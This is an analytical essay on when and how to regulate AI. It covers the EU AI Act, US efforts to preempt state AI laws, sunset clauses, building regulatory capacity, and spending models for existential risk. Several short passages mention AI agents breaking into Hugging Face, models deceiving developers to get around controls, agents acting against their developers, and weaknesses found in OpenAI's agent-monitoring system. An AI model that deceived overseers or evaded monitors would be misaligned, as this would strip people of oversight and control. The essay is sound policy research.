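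The evidence on how long laws last is patchy. In a 2010 study, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed American federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They rejected the idea that such programmes are almost impossible to end, and found that a programme's survival depended partly on how much the party balance in Congress had shifted since it was created. But these were spending programmes, and regulations may last longer because they cost the government little to keep.

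Other evidence comes from individual cases. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulation is "stickier" than people expect, and mention a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. The law is still in the U.S. Code. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and Parliament did not exempt light cars until 1896. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the rule kept people from learning how to behave around fast vehicles, so more of them were hurt after the repeal. If that is right, a strict early law can prevent people from gaining the experience needed to improve it.

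A mandatory review does not ensure that anyone corrects a law. In 1996 the European Union gave database makers a new property right and required the Commission to report on it every three years. The Commission published its first report in 2005, years late. It found no proof that the right had increased database production, and listed repeal as an option. Publishers wanted to keep the right, and it remains in force, though a 2023 law limited it for data from connected devices. The Commission also reviewed the Union's main data protection law in 2020 and 2024 without proposing changes to its core rules. It proposed some in 2025, when competitiveness had become a political priority.

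Reviews have more effect when a law expires unless legislators renew it. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on this basis since 1977, and its legislature has abolished around 40 of them outright, though most agencies survive.

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and to review the whole Act by August 2029. No provision expires if that review finds problems. The Act's one large correction so far, the Omnibus, came three years before the review deadline, after delays to standards and complaints from companies.

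### Acting early or waiting for better rules

The missing standards support the view that the Union passed the high-risk rules too early. Lawmakers set the dates before anyone had worked out in detail how a company could comply, and then had to change them at the last moment. With a few years' experience, they might have defined a safety component better in the first place.

It is harder to show that the Act drove investment away. European technology companies were behind American ones long before 2024, and firms that have withheld AI products from Europe have often blamed privacy or competition law. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission estimated that its package of digital reforms could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers much more than AI and leaves out companies that never started or that moved abroad.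 Amending the law may not bring them back, as with BASF's crop research.

If the Union had waited to pass a broad AI law, as the U.S. Congress has, the Commission would have had much less power to investigate the summer's break-ins. Companies might also have adopted practices that were hard to change later. For example, a developer that never recorded what data it used to train a model may be unable to reconstruct the list, even if a new law requires it.

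The power to demand information is the basis for the Commission's other powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can fine developers that do not reply or that give misleading answers. In October 2026 its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the break-ins. By 6 December the office was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

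The duty to report incidents may be less useful, because it depends on how the Act defines a "serious incident". The definition includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that causes none of these might not count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues for interpreting the duty in line with its purpose, so that regulators stay informed. The Commission can encourage that reading, but it cannot change the definition through a delegated act.

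The case for acting early is therefore stronger for the general-purpose chapter than for the high-risk rules. Reports and model evaluations can raise q, the chance that regulators discover a mistake in time, and records that nobody kept are hard to reconstruct later. Gibson and Tang's argument for caution also applies mainly to the most powerful models, since a faulty CV-sorting tool can seriously harm individuals but is not a near-existential danger. The Omnibus roughly followed this division, postponing the high-risk rules while leaving the duties for general-purpose models in force.

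## American proposals to bar state AI laws

The U.S. Congress has not passed a broad AI law like the European Union's, so states have been writing their own. Since 2025 the White House, many Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Each side fears a mistake that would be hard to undo. Supporters of preemption worry that states that regulate early may burden companies with rules that outlive their purpose, while opponents worry that if Congress bars state laws and then does nothing itself, nobody may be able to act when a problem appears.

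### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a proposed compromise would have shortened it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

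That November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders were trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, StateScoop reported. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds.

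A president cannot repeal a state law, but critics say the administration is trying to get the same result through the courts. A policy researcher quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* said the Justice Department "would be using litigation to create" a federal standard that Congress never passed. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's.

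By then Colorado had already given up its 2024 law, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law's main duties had taken effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Colorado legislators had wanted to revise the law before Trump's order, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits mattered. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but that would not bring back the 2024 law.

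In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the act would, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, follow them, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors to judge whether the plans were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

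The sponsors narrowed the ban and introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. This ban has no end date. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of another version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

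Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Republicans won't be able to pass a ban on state AI laws on their own, and Democrats can't easily pass strict federal rules because Trump could veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes this will produce a light federal law. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the present Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until Congress passes a law, states can keep passing their own and the Justice Department can keep suing them.

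### The argument for not passing AI bills yet

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, uses real option theory to argue against hurrying to pass AI laws, because lawmakers who act now give up the chance to write a better rule once they know more. Rinehart therefore thinks the best response to a fast-moving technology is often to wait and see where problems arise, and he rejects the usual worry that law is falling behind.

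Rinehart also argues that waiting does not leave people unprotected. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, discrimination and product recall law. Companies want clear rules, but a badly designed state law might be worse for them than uncertainty. Rinehart would leave speculative dangers to the federal government and argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

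The strength of this argument depends on what legislators would learn by waiting. They can find out which harms appear as people use AI, but they learn much less about which rules work, because somebody has to enforce a rule before anyone can see its effects. Colorado learned which duties companies would fight when it passed its 2024 law, but nobody will know whether the law would have reduced discrimination in hiring, because its duties never applied. If every legislature waits, the waiting rule's q is close to zero for questions about whether a rule works, as it was in Gans's model when the whole economy held back. American lawmakers can watch Europe, but the European Union has postponed its own rules for high-risk AI.

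Delay mostly harms people with no say in it, such as job applicants whom a faulty AI system rejects. Existing law reduces this harm by letting them sue for discrimination, but they can do so only if they discover that an AI system was involved. Lawsuits are also less useful against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Early rules also vary in how much they cost to undo. Suppose a new state law makes companies spend $20 million setting up incident reports, and a year's wait has an even chance of showing that the reports are useless. Waiting then saves $10 million on average, so the state should wait only if a year without reports does less harm than that. If the law instead made companies spend $2 billion redesigning their products, at the same odds, the state should wait unless the year's harm would exceed $1 billion. Rinehart's preference for detection therefore supports passing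 some AI laws early, because incident reports are a form of detection and cost relatively little to abandon.

Preemption would take the option to regulate AI from state legislatures, the lawmakers most likely to use it. States do pass AI bills, while Congress has considered many without passing a broad one. If Congress does nothing this year, it can still act next year, but that option is worth little if Congress is unlikely to use it, and the harm in the meantime may be irreversible.

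Rinehart's reasoning is also a reason to hesitate over preemption. A preemption bill is itself an AI bill, and Congress would be passing it before anyone knew what the states might have learned.

### What one national rule would save and what it would stop

The best case for preemption is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California changes how that model must be developed, people in the other 49 states are affected too, even though they can't vote there. If ten states required different audits, the developer would have to satisfy all ten. Early preemption would prevent this conflict. Removing it later would take several repeals or a federal law, and auditors and compliance staff whose jobs depended on the audits would have reason to oppose the change.

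Small developers might gain most from the June draft. A California law requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would override this law and apply transparency duties only to the largest companies. Under the draft, people in every state would also benefit from audits that many states would never have required.

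It is unclear how heavy a burden state AI laws now impose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* notes that most state AI laws require nothing of the companies that develop or deploy AI. Some set up study committees, for example, and others offer guidance to schools. The trade group estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed adoption.

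Opponents fear that Congress will block state AI laws and then fail to keep its own rules up to date. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the June draft would turn federal standards from a minimum into the most that states can require. He said states have protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

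The draft is evidence for the opponents' case. Trahan's office says it would turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards, and names California, New York and Illinois as the sources. California's governor signed the California law less than three months after the Senate struck out the ten-year ban. If the ban had passed, Obernolte and Trahan would have had much less state law to draw on. One year of state lawmaking changed what members of both parties in Congress proposed, and planners delay a decision in the hope of learning something that changes it.

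If developers apply California's rules everywhere, no other state can serve as a comparison. Regulators can still learn what an audit costs and what incident reports contain, but they can hardly tell whether the rules made a catastrophe less likely. Laws on the use of AI are better experiments, because one state can restrict AI in hiring while its neighbour does not, and researchers can compare the two. The ten-year ban would have stopped many of these experiments, whereas the June draft would have left most of them alone. The line between regulating use and regulating development is not always clear, however, because a rule about how a chatbot answers its users may force the developer to retrain the model.

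The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on any AI developer, but its federal duty would cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a smaller developer lost control of a model, state and federal governments might not hear about it.

A federal floor would leave states more freedom, but the industry would get less uniformity in return for accepting national rules. Courts might struggle to decide whether a law that requires more testing but less disclosure is "more protective". A floor would also prevent states from testing whether a lighter rule worked as well.

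### Ten years, three years or permanently

Suppose, with invented numbers, that conflicting state laws cost companies $2 billion a year and that a ban would save all of it. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes a new problem, which does $10 billion of harm a year until somebody legislates. States would legislate at once if they were free to, and Congress would do nothing until the ban ended.

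| Length of ban | Savings | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 5 years | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10 years | $20 billion | $27.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |

The savings grow in proportion to the length of the ban, but the harm grows faster. A problem that appears in the first year goes unaddressed for three years under a three-year ban and for ten years under a ten-year ban. With these numbers, a ban of more than seven years does more harm than good.

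A permanent ban looks better if Congress responds to new problems itself. The ban saves $2 billion a year, and its expected harm each year is $500 million multiplied by the average number of years Congress takes to act, so it is worthwhile if that average is below four years. People who trust Congress to act that quickly can reasonably prefer a permanent national rule, which companies could plan around, to a temporary one.

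The example favors preemption by leaving out the evidence that states would have produced and by assuming that states recover at once when a ban ends. A preempted law usually stays on the books, so a state could enforce it again without a new vote. But the state would lack the laws it would otherwise have written during the ban, and officials with experience applying them. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so a three-year ban would cover one or two of its regular sessions. The example also leaves out a point in preemption's favor, which is that the June draft's audits could prevent some of the harm.

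A three-year ban is the best of those in the table, but only if it ends after three years. If Congress extended it to ten years regardless of what had happened, the loss would be the same $7.5 billion. A three-year ban is therefore worth having only if the chance of such an extension is below about 29 percent.

### Whether temporary bans end

Congress has tried something very similar. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states for three years from taxing internet access, and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. It set up a commission to study the question in the meantime, which reported in 2000 but lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004, 2007, 2014 and 2015, and made it permanent in 2016. It let the ban lapse twice, once for more than a year, before restoring it. A few states that had taxed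 internet access before 1998 could keep doing so until 2020.

The 1998 act was meant partly to protect a young industry, which had matured by 2016. Internet companies and their customers gained from each renewal, while most states had never collected the tax and so had no revenue to lose. Preempting state AI laws could have the same effect. After three years without state rules on AI development, the companies that benefited could still lobby for renewal, but states would have few programmes to defend. Congress may also have renewed the tax ban because it thought the policy was working, so the renewals were not necessarily mistakes.

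Other temporary laws have ended. Congress passed the federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 for ten years and let it expire in 2004. Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining two allowed the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Its approaching expiry date helped bring about a law that ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the power itself lapsed in 2020.

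Wider studies suggest that sunset clauses make less difference than their supporters hope. Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 36 states had adopted sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews required by these laws took a lot of legislators' time. In a 2015 study of bills in the 2007–2009 Congress, Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. If a sunset clause wins over legislators who would reject a permanent ban on state AI laws, they are choosing between no ban and one that may well be renewed.

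A sunset clause still requires supporters of preemption to pass a new law to keep it, so a divided government could let it lapse. Without the clause, opponents would have to repeal preemption, which takes both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber. Trahan's office defended the three-year limit on similar grounds, saying it would force Congress to stay engaged.

Congress might not know more by then. Obernolte's summary of the June draft lists a study of federal rules that hold back AI, but no study of what happened in states that could not regulate AI development. The FRONTIER Act would require more evidence for a different power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding based on the facts at the time. Congress could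 not bind future Congresses to such a test, but it could let an agency extend preemption only after publishing evidence that federal rules were working.

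## Building the capacity to regulate later

A government that puts off AI rules may be unable to write good ones later. By then it may have no staff who understand the models, no right to see what developers know and no agency with the power to intervene. Winter and Bullock therefore propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend lavishly on the ability to regulate well later.

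They make four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or which policies would work.
- Because it would have military uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
- Institutions able to do this take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

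Opponents of regulation are most likely to reject the claim that oversight is inevitable. Winter and Bullock answer that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power do not want private citizens buying nuclear weapons. The comparison works only if AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which they treat as possible. The years of preparation matter most to the theory of waiting, because a government that wants the option to act later has to commit resources in advance.

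### Which later choices the measures preserve

Winter and Bullock start with two ways to get information from AI companies. Transparency rules make companies publish documents, while reporting rules make them send more sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office. Officials who know which dangers developers have found can make better choices later about what to regulate. Reporting can take little effort. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would have had to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits, so that a government could later decide whether to trust companies' own safety plans or replace them with binding rules.

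Protecting whistleblowers lets the government intervene when a company's reports leave out a danger that only some of its employees know about. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would cover warnings about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They point out that a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

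Agencies and allied governments can respond jointly to an emergency if they start sharing information before it happens. Once it begins, it would be too late to set up secure channels. The British and American testing centres already exchange some results. Governments could also assure rival developers that telling each other about safety problems does not violate competition law.

Flexible definitions let officials change which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It was built on an earlier model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had let an agency adjust the threshold, the agency could have responded without new legislation. Instead, the legislature would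 have had to pass another bill, and the European Union would likewise need new legislation to change the AI Act's core definitions. But the fixed figure was probably meant to reassure small companies that the law would never reach them. Legislators can also decide on rules now but have them take effect only if a specified event occurs, which delays the burden of complying.

A government with its own evaluators can decide whether to believe a developer's safety claims, but companies pay the skilled people it needs far more. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency.

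Better security at AI laboratories preserves the choice not to release a model. If a foreign government steals the weights, the developer cannot recall them, just as it cannot recall weights it has published. Winter and Bullock want the American government to write detailed security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

### What the first laws and evaluators have brought to light

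California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. The companies had mostly been doing this voluntarily, so the laws produced little new information at first. They mainly prevent developers from quietly ending the practice.

Both laws also require reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so probably not every break-in of this kind would count. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks, so it may leave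 out an engineer who discovers one by accident.

Evaluators working inside the companies can see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help competitors or malicious people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto their reports.

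In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

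Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. This may be because rivals would learn more from how a company speeds up research than from how it tests its agents. If so, public reports will have the least detail on the question that matters most for deciding when to regulate.

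Access still revealed more than a published safety plan would. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

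METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in it as of July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only such authority as the company can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors can use the law to get information. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission are useful for finding out what to ask, but a government will need its own right to the redacted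 evidence if it wants to act on the answers.

### Whether almost unlimited spending is justified

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

The value of building the capacity to regulate later depends on how much it improves the outcome. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for 340 million Americans. A measure with a 5 percent chance of achieving this is worth $17 billion, which would justify a reporting rule that costs $10 million but not a programme that costs $20 billion.

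The example also gives no way to choose between measures. Another measure with a 50 percent chance of the same success would be worth ten times as much, and governments should do it first if both need the same few experts. More money can't quickly produce more experts, and it can't add much time in Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 by Winter and Bullock's own count. A long fight over one measure may also use up the support that another needs, yet Winter and Bullock treat harm to innovation as the only downside worth worrying about.

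Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, offers a better way to set a limit. Jones assumes that people will develop AI whatever happens, and that the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People can consume their income or spend part of it on reducing the danger. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

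Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so people should spend a little under 2 percent of income.

The full model adds diminishing returns. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. If only people now alive count, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

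| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

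These sums are enormous, but the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other assumptions are unchanged. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and varying assumptions about what spending can achieve. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 13 percent.

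Spending in Jones's model reduces the danger directly, whereas regulatory capacity reduces it only if a government later uses it well. If that made spending on capacity a quarter as effective as spending in the model's main case, the optimal amount in the model would be zero. This is an argument against devoting a large share of GDP to capacity, but not against the cheaper measures, because Jones's formula describes returns to very large budgets and is a poor guide to a rule that requires five companies to send an email every few months.

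*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a less sensitive result. It finds that even a planner who accepted the lowest estimates of extinction risk among AI experts would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid that risk. This figure measures what safety would be worth, but a government would also need to know how much safety the money could buy.

Governments may be unwilling to spend anything like these amounts. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. But *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) points out that much of this spending protected the people who paid for it. Defence against asteroids is a closer comparison because it protects everybody. By Chevalier's rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about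 $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Most other countries spend almost nothing on it. Chevalier accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but warns that some countries may leave others to pay.

### Acting too late or regulating too much

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects to starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as Anthropic's chief executive has estimated, governments may still be collecting evidence when they need binding rules. Suppose it takes three years to build a capable agency, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone takes a decisive and irreversible step, such as launching an uncontrollable system. The chance that this happens before the agency is ready is about 49 percent.

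Winter and Bullock reply that long preparation times are a reason to start at once. They also think that much stricter policies, such as a treaty against advanced AI development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support capacity-building in the meantime. This is a good argument for pursuing both strict policies and capacity-building, but if the danger is likely to come before the agency is ready, it does not justify putting off a strict rule that could pass now.

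Capacity may also go unused. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would turn out to be redundant if AI progress stalled. That alone would not make them a mistake, since they are precautions. It would be worse if a danger appeared and officials could not agree that it was time to act. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, called this the harder problem. Rules that specify in advance what would trigger action could partly address it.

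Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency built to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out. They want elected officials to supervise the agencies closely, and note that most of the measures they propose collect information and don't restrict what companies may build. Bullock adds that AI companies may prefer a competent regulator if public alarm leads to sudden demands for new laws.

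But close supervision by politicians has its own danger. Another reader pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, which could make it harder to keep expert staff. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because they worry about abuse of power. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

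Some people would leave most of the work to private regulators. Winter and Bullock also see a large role for them, but argue that a private body cannot force a reckless company to comply, and that the leading proposals still rely on a competent government office to license the regulators.

### Preparing society for harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want societal resilience to become the main defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controlling a few developers would not be enough.

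Resilience helps even when a government finds out about a danger too late. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers loses less in a cyberattack, whether the attacker used a closed model or a downloaded one. In the waiting rule, resilience lowers the loss L, while Winter and Bullock's measures mainly raise q. Resilience also reduces the harm done during a delay, so governments can wait longer before choosing a rule.

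Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

But resilience would do little against a system that could kill everyone or take permanent control. How much to rely on it therefore depends partly on how soon AI could automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is consistent with this, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues also see rapid progress. If AI soon becomes as good at open-ended research as it is at those tasks, there will be much less time to adapt, and governments will need ways to act on developers directly.

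### Building the means to halt AI

In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, proposed that countries first build an "off switch". This would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and countries could begin building it before agreeing on when to use it. Kapoor and colleagues are sceptical of making a slowdown the main defence, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

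A government can already stop people from using a particular model. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. Halting development would be harder because the government would also have to know where companies were training new models and verify that they had stopped. Developers abroad could carry on unless their governments cooperated.

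Unlike a reporting rule, a power to halt AI could do great damage if a government abused it. In a hypothetical case, the power has a 2 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units and a 10 percent chance of being misused, which would cause a loss of 100. The expected gain of 20 is twice the expected loss of 10, so the power is worth creating, but it would not be if the chance of misuse were above 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on halt orders would reduce the damage from misuse, but officials might struggle to justify renewing an order if they had stopped the work before anyone could establish how dangerous the work was.
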